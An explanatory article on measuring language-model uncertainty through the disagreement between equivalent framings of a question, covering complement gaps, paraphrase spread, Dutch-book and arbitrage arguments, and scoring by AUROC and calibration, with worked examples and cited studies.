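# Disagreement between equivalent framings of a question as a measure of a language model's uncertainty

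## What the gap is and how an uncertainty signal is scored

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, may answer the same question differently when the wording changes. Researchers have proposed using the size of that disagreement to measure the model's uncertainty. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and anyone can see the contradiction without knowing the correct answer. Researchers can therefore measure this disagreement even on unsettled questions, such as forecasts. They still need known answers to test whether models contradict themselves mostly on the questions they get wrong.

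Suppose we ask a model for the probability that a minor eighteenth-century composer died before 1750, and it gives 0.6. In a fresh session, we ask for the probability that the composer died in 1750 or later, and it gives 0.6 again. Exactly one of these is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. The excess of 0.2 is the complement gap. In a third session, we reword the first question and ask for the probability that the composer's last year of life was 1749 or earlier. The model gives 0.5. The paraphrase spread is the variation across wordings with the same meaning, here 0.1.

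Measured gaps can be larger than that. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) showed pairs of sentences to Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, and asked how the second sentence relates to the first. One of the three labels is "entailment", meaning the first sentence makes the second definitely true. On average, the model gave 0.11 to the claim that the label is entailment and 0.42 to the claim that it is not. Those add up to 0.53, a gap of −0.47.

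### Which framings are equivalent

Two framings, or ways of putting a question, are equivalent if the answer to one determines the answer to the other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, derive rules for forecasts from such relations between questions. A model's probabilities for a question and its negation must add up to 1, and its probabilities for two paraphrases must be equal. In their example, a model breaks the first rule by giving a probability of 0.5 to Trump winning the US presidency and 0.7 to someone else winning it.

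"Someone other than Trump" covers every other possible winner, unlike a named rival. Paleka and colleagues also describe a forecaster that gives the Democratic and Republican parties a 60% chance each of winning, which is incoherent because both cannot win. But 45% each could be sensible, with the last 10% left for a third party, so for rivals only a sum above 1 proves an error. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, treated "Trump wins the state" and "Biden wins the state" as complements, which makes little difference in American state contests. The two probabilities' sum differed from 1 by an average of 0.00004 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.248 for human participants. However, GPT-5's context included its seven most recent questions and answers, so it may have matched some of its answers to earlier ones.

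Outcomes that void a question cause a different problem. For example, a bill might have a 50% chance of reaching a vote and, if it does, a 60% chance of passing. If the two answers to "If the bill reaches a vote, will it pass?" are conditional probabilities, they are 0.6 and 0.4. If they are instead the chances that the question resolves "yes" or "no", they are 0.3 and 0.2, and the gap is −0.5 even though the answers are coherent. Paleka and colleagues handle this by allowing conditional questions a third resolution, "None".

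Negation works even less well for open questions, because it changes the set of possible answers. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands of correct answers, so a reply of "Paris" doesn't show how confident the model is that the capital is Madrid. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on pairs of original and negated questions. When the models answered the original question correctly, they repeated that answer to the negated one in 37–71% of cases. They did this more often when they were more confident in the original answer, so treating these contradictions as signs of uncertainty would tend to flag the questions the models were more confident about.

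Even a yes/no question is easy to negate badly. "Likely" and "unlikely" look like opposites, but the numbers that models attach to them need not add up to 100, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) defines a separate complementarity gap for such word pairs. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) warns that the rhetorical force of questions like "Is it not correct that...?" can push a model to agree with the questioner. Li and colleagues avoided this by asking "Is it true that the label is not X?" They also reran their comparison without labels such as "contradiction", whose negation amounts to a double negative. Models now write most test questions, so the negations also need to be checked. Paleka and colleagues used a second model call to reject pairs in which one question did not truly negate the other, while Freedman and Toni (2025), in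 *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, checked theirs by hand.

Finally, the two framings should be posed in separate sessions. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that GPT-4's consistency violations nearly disappeared when it was instructed to derive the opposite question and answer both together. A model given both questions can make its answers consistent without having any more information about the subject. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) therefore puts each question in an independent session, which also resembles ordinary use, where different questions come from people who share no context.

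### The formulas

Write $p(A)$ for the probability that a model gives to an event and $p(\neg A)$ for the probability it gives to the complement. The complement gap is

$$g = p(A) + p(\neg A) - 1.$$

A positive gap means that the two probabilities add up to more than 1, and a negative gap means that they add up to less. Researchers normally use the absolute value $|g|$ as the uncertainty score. Over many questions, the average of $|g|$ can differ considerably from the average of $g$, because positive and negative gaps cancel in the average of $g$. Li and colleagues found an average absolute gap of 0.122 but an average signed gap of only +0.054 when Qwen3.8-27B stated its probabilities in writing. They also counted the pairs in which both probabilities were on the same side of 0.5. For such a pair, a system that uses 0.5 as its threshold would accept both the statement and its negation, or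 reject both.

The plain gap gives a discrepancy of 0.1 the same weight however high or low the probabilities are. Paleka and colleagues object that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its complement therefore score the same as forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, although the second pair almost rules out the complement while giving the event only an 89% chance. Their alternative measures the profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading against the two forecasts, which is about 0.01 for the first pair and about 0.06 for the second.

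For $m$ wordings with the same meaning and probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, one natural measure of paraphrase spread is the standard deviation,

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(p_j - \bar p)^2},$$

where $\bar p$ is their mean. With only two wordings the simple difference $|p_1 - p_2|$ does the job, and Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use that version.

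There are several ways to get the probabilities these formulas use, and the simplest is to ask the model for them. A probability the model states in its reply is called a verbalized confidence. Freedman and Toni's prompt requests a confidence between 0% and 100% that a statement is correct, with no other text, and they take the mean of five replies. They then report the share of statement pairs whose two confidences add up to a total that differs from 100% by more than 5, 10 and 15 points. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the total differed by more than 10 points in 59% of pairs.

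A second way skips the written number. A model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and computes a probability for every candidate before it picks. One can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probabilities of the two replies. In the normalized form that Matta and colleagues give,

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{"True"})}{P(\text{"True"}) + P(\text{"False"})}.$$

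The complement gap is then $P(\text{True})$ for the claim plus $P(\text{True})$ for its denial, minus 1. It can differ from the gap in stated probabilities, so a gap depends on both the model and the method of reading its probabilities. Li and colleagues measured an average absolute gap of 0.293 using the probabilities of the tokens "yes" and "no", compared with 0.122 when the same model stated its probabilities in writing for the same questions. The average signed gap also changed sign, from +0.054 for the written probabilities to −0.264 for the token probabilities.

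Where neither number is available, one can run each question $k$ times and count. If the model says "yes" to the event $y_A$ times and to the complement $y_{\neg A}$ times, then

$$g = \frac{y_A}{k} + \frac{y_{\neg A}}{k} - 1.$$

Estimating this gap by counting answers adds noise. If each framing is run ten times and the model answers "yes" half the time, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.22 from chance alone, which is larger than the gap in the composer example.

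Short answers such as names have no complement, but they do have a paraphrase spread. Let $q_1(c)$ and $q_2(c)$ be the shares of runs that give answer $c$ under two wordings, after grouping answers that mean the same. Then

$$s = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |q_1(c) - q_2(c)|$$

is 0 when the wording makes no difference and 1 when the two sets of answers do not overlap. Simply counting mismatches between the two sets would not do: a model that says "Haydn" half the time and "Mozart" half the time under both wordings would produce 50% mismatches, all of them from sampling.

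Part of any gap between framings is sampling variance, the amount by which answers vary when the same prompt is run several times. Another part may be response bias, a tendency to say yes or to give high numbers whatever the content. A model that adds 0.1 to every probability shows a gap of 0.2 on every question, including those where it has little uncertainty. Li and colleagues estimated the sampling variance for Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, by asking every question twice. Sampling variance alone would have produced an average gap of 0.013, compared with the 0.064 they measured.

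*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used rewording for a similar purpose. It tested a harder rule than adding up to 1: the probability of an event must equal the average of its probabilities under each possible hidden cause, weighted by how likely each cause is. Some items were asked in three wordings to separate discrepancies that vary with the phrasing from those that persist. Two of the seven models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 on the log-odds scale, or roughly 6 percentage points near a probability of 50%. Most of GLM's discrepancy was instability, which averaging would reduce, while Gemini's persisted under every wording.

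Potash also reports that these frontier models almost always pass simple checks, including whether the probabilities they give an event and its complement add up to 1. A gap that is always near zero cannot separate good answers from bad ones. However, the problems were short and supplied their own evidence, so this result may not carry over to questions about obscure facts.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

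A model can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge or because the outcome is a matter of chance. More information could reduce the first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the second, called aleatoric uncertainty. Three invented pairs of answers show how the complement gap relates to each.

| Question | Event | Complement | Gap | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will this fair coin land heads? | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Pure chance; both answers are right |
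| Did the obscure composer die before 1750? | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Missing knowledge |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | Confident misconception; wrong |

The coin and composer rows are encouraging because both involve real uncertainty, but the gap is zero for the coin, which no reference book could settle, and not for the composer. A confidence score alone would rate the coin as more doubtful. The third row is discouraging because a model that has thoroughly absorbed an error can be as coherent about it as about a truth. Andrews and Sarkar give the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by precisely 150% and is perfectly coherent. Ignorance doesn't have to produce a gap either. A model that knew nothing about the composer could answer 0.5 and 0.5, exactly as it might for the coin. Li and colleagues make the same point about their three-label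 questions, where a system that always gives 1/3 to a label and 2/3 to its complement passes every check, though its answers give no information about the item.

The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the table suggests. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. The paper proposes counting uncertainty as epistemic if the available experiments can reduce it. This definition affects how ambiguous prompts are classified. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes the uncertainty in "What is the capital of this country?" as aleatoric, because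 even a perfect model could not resolve it. Under the first paper's definition it is epistemic, because the model could ask which country the user means.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) list sensitivity to phrasing under input uncertainty, separately from the gaps in knowledge that they attribute to a model's parameters. A large spread in answers across paraphrases could therefore mean that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or only that it is sensitive to phrasing.

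### Rival signals

The main alternative is repeated sampling, which runs the same prompt several times and takes the share of runs that give the most common answer as a score, called self-consistency. This score can be high even when the answer is wrong, because a model can repeat the same error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that several questions in GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, produced the same unanimous wrong answer for everyone who ran them.

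Semantic entropy refines repeated sampling for free text. It groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and then computes the entropy of the groups. The entropy is zero when all answers fall into one group and grows as the answers spread more evenly over more groups.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right. It is trained on the model's internal activations, which are the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. Using a probe therefore requires access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial models rarely have. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) compares a probe with signals from the model's output, such as token probabilities and hedging language.

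### Scoring a signal against correct answers

All of these signals give each question an uncertainty score, and researchers judge them by how well the score predicts errors. The most common measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

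In an example with five questions, the model gets two wrong, with absolute gaps of 0.30 and 0.10, and three right, with gaps of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.00. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs, and the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the wrong answer has the larger gap. The gap of 0.30 is larger than all three gaps for right answers, and the gap of 0.10 is larger than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half, and a signal that carries no information gets 0.5. With only five questions the figure means very little, because changing the gap of 0.20 to 0.09 would raise the AUROC to 1.

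Selective answering uses the same ranking to decide which questions the model answers. The model answers where the signal is low and abstains elsewhere. In the example, answering all five questions gives an error rate of 40%. Abstaining on the question with the largest gap leaves one error in four answers, or 25%. Answering only the two questions with the smallest gaps gives no errors but leaves three questions unanswered. A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of questions answered. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, no confidence signal for the small model gpt-4.1-mini was good enough on its own to decide when to defer on hard benchmarks.

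Calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are right. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. If a model gives ten answers at 0.8 and six are right, the difference for that bin is 0.2. Matta and colleagues use a variant that squares the differences before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives large differences more weight.

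The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. A probability of 0.95 for something false scores about 0.90, while a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether the statement is true or false, which is why Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than 0.25. Forecasters score better both by being calibrated and by separating likely events from unlikely ones.

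A model can have good calibration or good ranking without the other. Matta and colleagues give the extreme case of a predictor that always reports the model's overall accuracy, say 60%. Its calibration error is exactly zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. Conversely, a model that gives 0.99 to each right answer and 0.98 to each wrong one ranks them perfectly, but if 40% of its answers are wrong, its confidence is much too high.

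The second fault is much easier to repair. Given questions with known answers, one can map 0.98 to a low confidence and 0.99 to a high one, which preserves the order and therefore the AUROC. No such mapping can improve the constant predictor's AUROC. The complement gap needs this step anyway, because a gap of 0.2 is not a probability of error and has no calibration error until it is converted into a confidence using labelled questions.

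In practice, calibration and ranking often fail together. Matta and colleagues compared three methods on 1,500 short factual questions with one Qwen reasoning model. Stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.778 and an AUROC of 0.559, while P(True) had 0.700 and 0.596. Both methods put nearly all their scores near the extremes, which left few differences to rank answers by and made the scores very inaccurate as probabilities. The third method, the share of 16 samples that agreed with the answer, did much better, with 0.251 and 0.825. An error of 0.251 is still large if the share is to be read as a probability, but the ranking was good enough to help decide which answers to check.

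## What probability theory says a gap can and cannot reveal

A nonzero complement gap shows that at least one of a model's two probabilities is wrong, but not which one. Whether gaps are larger on the questions a model gets wrong depends on what causes the gaps.

### The Dutch book

In the composer example, the model gave 0.6 to a death before 1750 and 0.6 to a death in 1750 or later. Suppose a gambler treats both numbers as fair prices. A bookmaker can then sell the gambler two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the composer died before 1750 and one that pays $1 if the composer died in 1750 or later. Exactly one ticket pays, so the gambler spends $1.20, receives $1 and loses 20 cents regardless of when the composer died. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. With $1 tickets, the guaranteed loss equals the gap. If the two prices add up to less than $1, the bookmaker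 buys both tickets from the gambler instead.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general theorem that if betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. It also gives the converse, which Lehman and Kemeny proved independently in 1955. Prices that obey the rules allow no guaranteed loss, at least if one restricts the kinds of bets. Checking for guaranteed losses can therefore miss ignorance, because a model's probabilities can obey the rules and still give 0.95 to Sydney being Australia's capital. A gambler who follows that model will lose money, but only to a bookmaker who knows that the capital is Canberra.

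Philosophers disagree about whether a Dutch book shows that incoherence is irrational. A gambler can decline to bet, and incoherent prices would guarantee the gambler a profit if the bookmaker took the wrong side of the bets. Incoherence can even look reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who must judge a logical truth without being able to tell that it is one. Coherence requires a probability of 1, but 0.5 may reflect the person's evidence better. The complement gap would miss this violation, since 0.5 for the statement and 0.5 for its negation add up to 1.

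These objections matter less here, because the question is whether incoherence indicates inaccuracy. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) prove a theorem about accuracy that involves no bets. It applies to any proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The theorem shows that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way.

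For an event and its complement, subtracting half the gap from each probability gives the rival under the Brier score. The composer answers of 0.6 and 0.6 have a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whenever he died, while answers of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total of 0.50. In general, the correction lowers the total by $g^2/2$, where $g$ is the gap. Removing a gap of 0.2 therefore lowers the penalty by only 0.02, while knowing the composer's dates would eliminate the whole 0.52.

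### The arbitrage score

The profit from a Dutch book at fixed prices has no natural size, because it grows with the number of tickets the bookmaker sells to the gambler. Paleka and colleagues make the profit finite by letting the price move with each trade. In their market, a trader who moves the price of a claim from $q$ to $r$ earns $\ln r - \ln q$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-r) - \ln(1-q)$ if it is false.

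Let $x$ be the model's probability for the event and $y$ its probability for the complement. The trader moves the event's price to $r$ and the complement's to $1-r$, so that the two prices are coherent. If the event happens, the trader's profit on both claims together is

$$2\ln r - \ln\big[x(1-y)\big],$$

and if it does not happen, the profit is

$$2\ln(1-r) - \ln\big[(1-x)y\big].$$

Raising $r$ increases the profit if the event happens and reduces it otherwise. The trader therefore gets the largest guaranteed profit by choosing the $r$ that makes the two equal:

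$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \sqrt{\frac{x(1-y)}{(1-x)y}}.$$

Putting this $r$ back into either expression gives the arbitrage score,

$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{x(1-y)} + \sqrt{(1-x)y}\right).$$

For 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.447 and 0.548. They add up to 0.995, so the score is about 0.010. For 0.89 and 0.01, the square roots are 0.939 and 0.033. They add up to 0.972, so the score is about 0.057. Both gaps are 0.1 in size, but the guaranteed profit is more than five times as large for the second pair.

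The difference is easier to see in odds. A probability of $y$ for the complement implies $1-y$ for the event. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 therefore gives the event two probabilities, 0.5 and 0.4, or odds of 1 to 1 and 2 to 3. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 gives it probabilities of 0.89 and 0.99, or odds of about 8 to 1 and 99 to 1. The complement gap, $x - (1-y)$, is the difference between a stated and an implied probability of the same event. This relates it to paraphrase spread, and Paleka and colleagues note that replacing the second wording's probability with $1-y$ turns their formula for paraphrases into the one for complements.

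Because the arbitrage score is sensitive near 0 and 1, a model that gives 0.99 to an event and 0 to its complement also scores 0.010, the level at which Paleka and colleagues start to count a violation. Yet one percentage point is the smallest possible discrepancy for a model that answers in whole percentages. The score is therefore better suited to forecasts of rare events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, than to models that round.

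### A lower bound on error

Let $p$ be the correct probability of the event. It is 1 or 0 for a settled fact, and for a forecast it is whatever the evidence supports. The gap is then the sum of two signed errors:

$$g = x + y - 1 = (x - p) + \big(y - (1-p)\big).$$

By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, so

$$|g| \le |x - p| + |y - (1-p)|.$$

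The two errors add up to at least the size of the gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. In the composer example, at least one answer is off by 0.1 or more. Potash applies the same inequality to the harder rule about hidden causes and warns that some of the correlation between incoherence and error follows from arithmetic, because a large discrepancy requires a large error somewhere.

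The bound is loose for settled facts. If the composer died in 1748, the errors are 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to 1, five times the gap of 0.2. The errors of a model that answers 0.5 and 0.5 also add up to 1, but its gap is 0, so the lower bound on its errors is 0 too.

A small gap does not imply small errors. The answers about Sydney have a gap of zero and errors of 0.95 each. Paleka and colleagues point to a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. It passes the complement check because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, and it passes every paraphrase check because its answer never changes. Checks on combinations of events can catch some simple strategies like this one that rewording cannot. The probability of A times the probability of B given A should equal the probability of both, but this forecaster gives 0.25 for the product and 0.5 for "both". Even so, a model that reasons correctly from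 a false premise can pass all of these checks.

### Which causes leave a gap

A simple model of the two answers separates the possible causes. Let $p$ again be the correct probability, $s$ a mistaken belief, $b$ a response bias toward high numbers, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ random noise. The model's answers are

$$x = p + s + b + e_1, \qquad y = 1 - p - s + b + e_2.$$

The mistaken belief raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount. Response bias raises both. Adding the answers and subtracting 1 gives

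$$g = 2b + e_1 + e_2.$$

Both $p$ and $s$ have cancelled. The gap contains no trace of the mistaken belief, however large it is.

One might hope to improve the answer by averaging the two framings, taking $x$ from one and $1-y$ from the other. The result is

$$\frac{x + (1-y)}{2} = p + s + \frac{e_1 - e_2}{2}.$$

Averaging removes the bias and reduces the noise but keeps all of $s$. For example, suppose the correct probability of an event is 0.2, but the model's underlying estimate is 0.5. With a bias of 0.05 in both answers and noise of +0.02 and −0.04, the model gives 0.57 for the event and 0.51 for its complement. These sum to 1.08, so the gap is 0.08. The second answer implies a probability of 0.49 for the event, and averaging that with 0.57 gives 0.53, which is close to the model's underlying estimate but far from the correct probability.

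Noise alone can also make a coherent model look incoherent. If each answer has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average absolute gap is about 0.11 even with no bias. Averaging repeated answers to each question reduces the noise but leaves the bias. The average signed gap estimates twice the bias.

So the gap tracks ignorance only if bias or noise is larger when the model knows less. This is plausible, because a model with little information about a composer may have nothing to outweigh the influence of the word "before" or a habit of agreeing with the questioner. But the rules of probability don't require it, and if bias and noise are equally large on every question, ranking questions by their gaps is no better than ranking them at random.

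Gaps can also predict errors without adding new information. Suppose the bias shifts every answer by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), as may happen because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With a shift of 0.2, a belief of 0.5 produces a gap of about 0.10, and a belief of 0.95 produces a gap of about 0.02. The gap then measures how close the model's belief is to 0.5. It would be largest for a fair coin, even though the model lacks no relevant information, and small for confident misconceptions. If models are more often wrong when they are less confident, such a gap would predict errors, but only as well as the stated confidence already does.

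The simple model assumes that $s$ is the same under both framings, but it may differ. A question about the event might bring up a popular myth that a question about the complement does not. If the mistakes under the two framings are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the gap also contains $s_1 - s_2$, so a large gap may reveal a false belief that depends on the framing. Misconceptions that the language model holds under every framing still cancel.

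Response bias also usually cancels across paraphrases. Because they all concern the same event, a tendency toward high numbers raises all the answers together and leaves their spread unchanged. A complement pair can therefore reveal a bias that paraphrases would not, however many are used.

### Variation between wordings and within them

Suppose we ask a yes/no question in two wordings and run each many times. The model says "yes" in 80% of runs under one wording and 40% under the other. With "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0, the overall mean is 0.6 and the total variance is 0.24. Part of that is randomness that appears when a single wording is repeated, and part is the effect of the wording. The law of total variance splits them exactly. If $Y$ is the answer and $W$ the wording,

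$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}_W\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid W]\big).$$

The variances within the two wordings are 0.16 and 0.24, which average 0.20. The means of 0.8 and 0.4 have a variance of 0.04. So the wording accounts for a sixth of the total variance of 0.24.

This requires knowing the true mean for each wording, which in practice researchers estimate from a few runs. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time under every wording, and each wording is run twice. About a quarter of the wordings will get two "yes" answers, a quarter will get two "no" answers, and half will get one of each. The shares of "yes" will then have a variance of 0.125 across wordings, half of the total variance of 0.25, even though the wording has no effect.

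With $n$ runs per wording, sampling adds the within-wording variance divided by $n$ to the variance of the estimated means. The corrected estimate subtracts it:

$$\text{between-wording variance} \approx \mathrm{Var}(\text{estimated means}) - \frac{\text{within-wording variance}}{n}.$$

*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning to set a baseline. If a model is insensitive to wording, about $1/n$ of the variance will still appear to lie between wordings, where $n$ is the number of runs per wording. That share is 17% with six runs and 50% with two, so a raw share of 50% could mean great sensitivity or none, depending on the number of runs. Many low-compute tests use only one run per wording, so they cannot separate the variance between wordings from the variance between runs of the same wording.

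Free-text answers have no obvious variance, so Cox and colleagues represent each answer as a vector of numbers and add up the variances of the coordinates. The split works as before, and two answers with similar meanings count as a small difference instead of a complete mismatch.

What counts as noise depends on the purpose. Potash compared three wordings and treated the variation between them as noise. The method averages each discrepancy over the wordings, squares the average, and subtracts a third of the variance across wordings. The model answered each wording only once, so the subtracted term also includes ordinary sampling variance.

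### The label "epistemic"

Cox and colleagues call the between-wording part epistemic and the within-wording part aleatoric. They took these labels from a standard decomposition that varies something else, the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training sets. As *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives it,

$$H(y \mid x) = H(y \mid x, \theta) + I(y; \theta),$$

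where $x$ is now the input, $y$ the prediction and $\theta$ the parameters. $H$ is entropy, and the last term, called mutual information, measures how much models with different parameters disagree. If many settings of the parameters fit the training data equally well but disagree about the composer, more data could settle the matter, so it makes sense to call their disagreement epistemic. The paper adds that nobody has a tractable way to estimate this term for models as large as language models. Varying the wording is far cheaper than training many models, which probably explains some of its appeal.

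There is a good argument for calling disagreement between framings epistemic. Rewording a question about a coin does not change the coin, so a change in the answer must come from the model, not from chance in the world. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues count uncertainty as epistemic if an available experiment can reduce it. They include uncertainty due to the prompt's template, because someone can try several templates and choose one that makes the model's answers less uncertain.

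But averaging over a hundred wordings reduces this uncertainty by nearly eliminating the wording effect, without providing any information about when the composer died. A model with no information about the subject can also give the same answer, such as 0.5, under every wording. And sensitivity to wording can change when knowledge probably doesn't. Cox and colleagues found more of it in the chat version of Llama 2 than in its base model.

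Other researchers have given a similar term the opposite label. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that varies a question's context to bring out different interpretations, and treats disagreement between these interpretations as aleatoric. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reject this label because the user can clarify the question. The conflict arises partly from what is varied, since a clarification narrows the meaning of an ambiguous question, whereas a paraphrase is supposed to preserve it. A careless paraphrase also narrows the meaning somewhat, so its effect on the answers mixes ambiguity with sensitivity to wording.

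Some authors would drop the two-way split. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, argues that forcing every uncertainty into one of two classes creates conflicts. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) instead distinguishes ambiguity in the input, gaps in knowledge, and randomness in how the model picks its words. If a model gives different answers to two clear paraphrases, and each answer is stable across runs, the disagreement does not fit any of these three neatly unless we already know that missing knowledge is the cause. Cox and colleagues also offer a plainer name, "paraphrase uncertainty", which describes the measurement and leaves its cause open. That name is safer because the experiments still have to find out whether this quantity is larger where models lack knowledge.

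### When rephrasing recovers the model's own probabilities

In *Just rephrase it!*, Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect that rewording a question can produce useful confidence scores. They consider a model that always gives its most probable answer, so repeating one prompt yields no variation. Users of a closed model see the answer but not its probability. Under certain assumptions, the share of rewordings that produce the same answer equals that hidden probability.

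Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. At its last layer the model turns the question into a list of numbers, and a weighted sum of these gives a margin $m$. The model answers A if the margin is positive and B if it is negative. Its internal probability for A is

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}},$$

so a margin of 0 gives 0.5 and a margin of 1 gives 0.73. Now let $m$ be the margin for the average wording, and suppose that each rewording adds a random amount $\rho$ to it. The model answers A whenever $m + \rho > 0$, and the share of rewordings that yield A is

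$$P(\rho > -m) = 1 - F(-m) = F(m),$$

where $F(t)$ is the probability that $\rho$ is at most $t$, and the last step holds if the noise is symmetric around zero. If $\rho$ has a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one, then $F(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. This is the formula for $p(A)$. With a margin of 1, the model gives answer A to 73% of the rewordings, and a user who counts answers recovers the 0.73 without access to the model's internals.

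The proof covers only the case of two answers, though Yang and colleagues expect the result to be informative when two options are much more probable than the rest. The noise must also have a mean of zero, so the result fails if rewordings systematically favour one answer. The most demanding assumption is that the noise follows a logistic distribution with a scale of exactly 1. Yang and colleagues found that the noise approximately matched a logistic curve for one combination of model, dataset and rewording method, but they acknowledge that its scale is generally unknown.

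The share depends heavily on that size. With scale $k$, it becomes $1/(1+e^{-m/k})$. For a margin of 1, doubling the scale lowers the share from 0.73 to 0.62, and halving it raises the share to 0.88. The choice of how heavily to reword the questions therefore affects how confident the model appears.

Yang and colleagues treat the case of other scales with an approximation,

$$\text{share} \approx 0.5 + \frac{p(A) - 0.5}{k},$$

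where $k$ combines the noise from rewording with the noise from random sampling. Noise with a scale above 1 pulls the share toward 0.5, which can help a model that is overconfident. The approximation is good near 0.5 and poor for confident answers. With a margin of 4 and a scale of 2, it gives 0.74, while the exact share is 0.88.

Even if every assumption holds, the method recovers what the model's last layer computes, and that can be wrong. A model with a margin of 3 in favour of Sydney will name Sydney as Australia's capital under about 95% of rewordings. The mistaken belief remains in the average margin, just as $s$ remained in the average of the two framings.

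Exact recovery would also mean that rewording adds nothing for users who can already see the model's probabilities, since both scores would rank the questions in the same order. Yang and colleagues found a higher AUROC for rewording than for those probabilities in all nine of their comparisons, although rewording also changed which answers the model gave. Any extra information from rewording must come from a departure from the assumptions. The most useful departure would be noise that is larger on questions the model is more likely to get wrong, because agreement would then fall most on those questions.

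## Paraphrase experiments on question answering

Only experiments can show whether a model's answers vary more across wordings on the questions it gets wrong. Researchers had worked out the basic procedure by 2023. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as follows:

1. A prompt asks the model for ten questions equivalent to the original.
2. Another prompt asks whether each new question means the same as the original, and the researchers drop those that fail.
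3. The model answers each remaining question.
4. The uncertainty score is the share of these answers that conflict with the model's answer to the original question.
5. The researchers grade the original answers and calculate how well the score separates wrong ones from right ones.

The experiments look for conflicts by comparing question-answer pairs, because rewording a question can change the answer from "yes" to "no" while the pair still means the same thing. For example, answering "yes" to "Is 3691 a prime number?" is consistent with answering "no" to "Does 3691 have a factor other than 1 and itself?"

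In one example, the model wrongly denies that 3691 is prime in all three runs, so repeated sampling would rate the answer as certain. When the question is reworded in three ways, the model says each time that the number is prime. On 500 such questions, the AUROC was 0.659 with ten repeats of the original question and 0.994 with ten rewordings. On 500 questions about American senators, using rewordings instead of repeats raised it from 0.561 to 0.997.

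These high figures are not very informative. Every number in the first set is prime, so the correct answer is always "yes", and the researchers wrote "no" as every wrong answer. A model that says "yes" to every reworded question would therefore reach an AUROC of 1 even if it couldn't identify primes. Two smaller sets are more informative, because the model produced the wrong answers and people graded them. Rewording raised the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.813 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 0.705 to 0.772 on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. The gains with GPT-4 were about as large.

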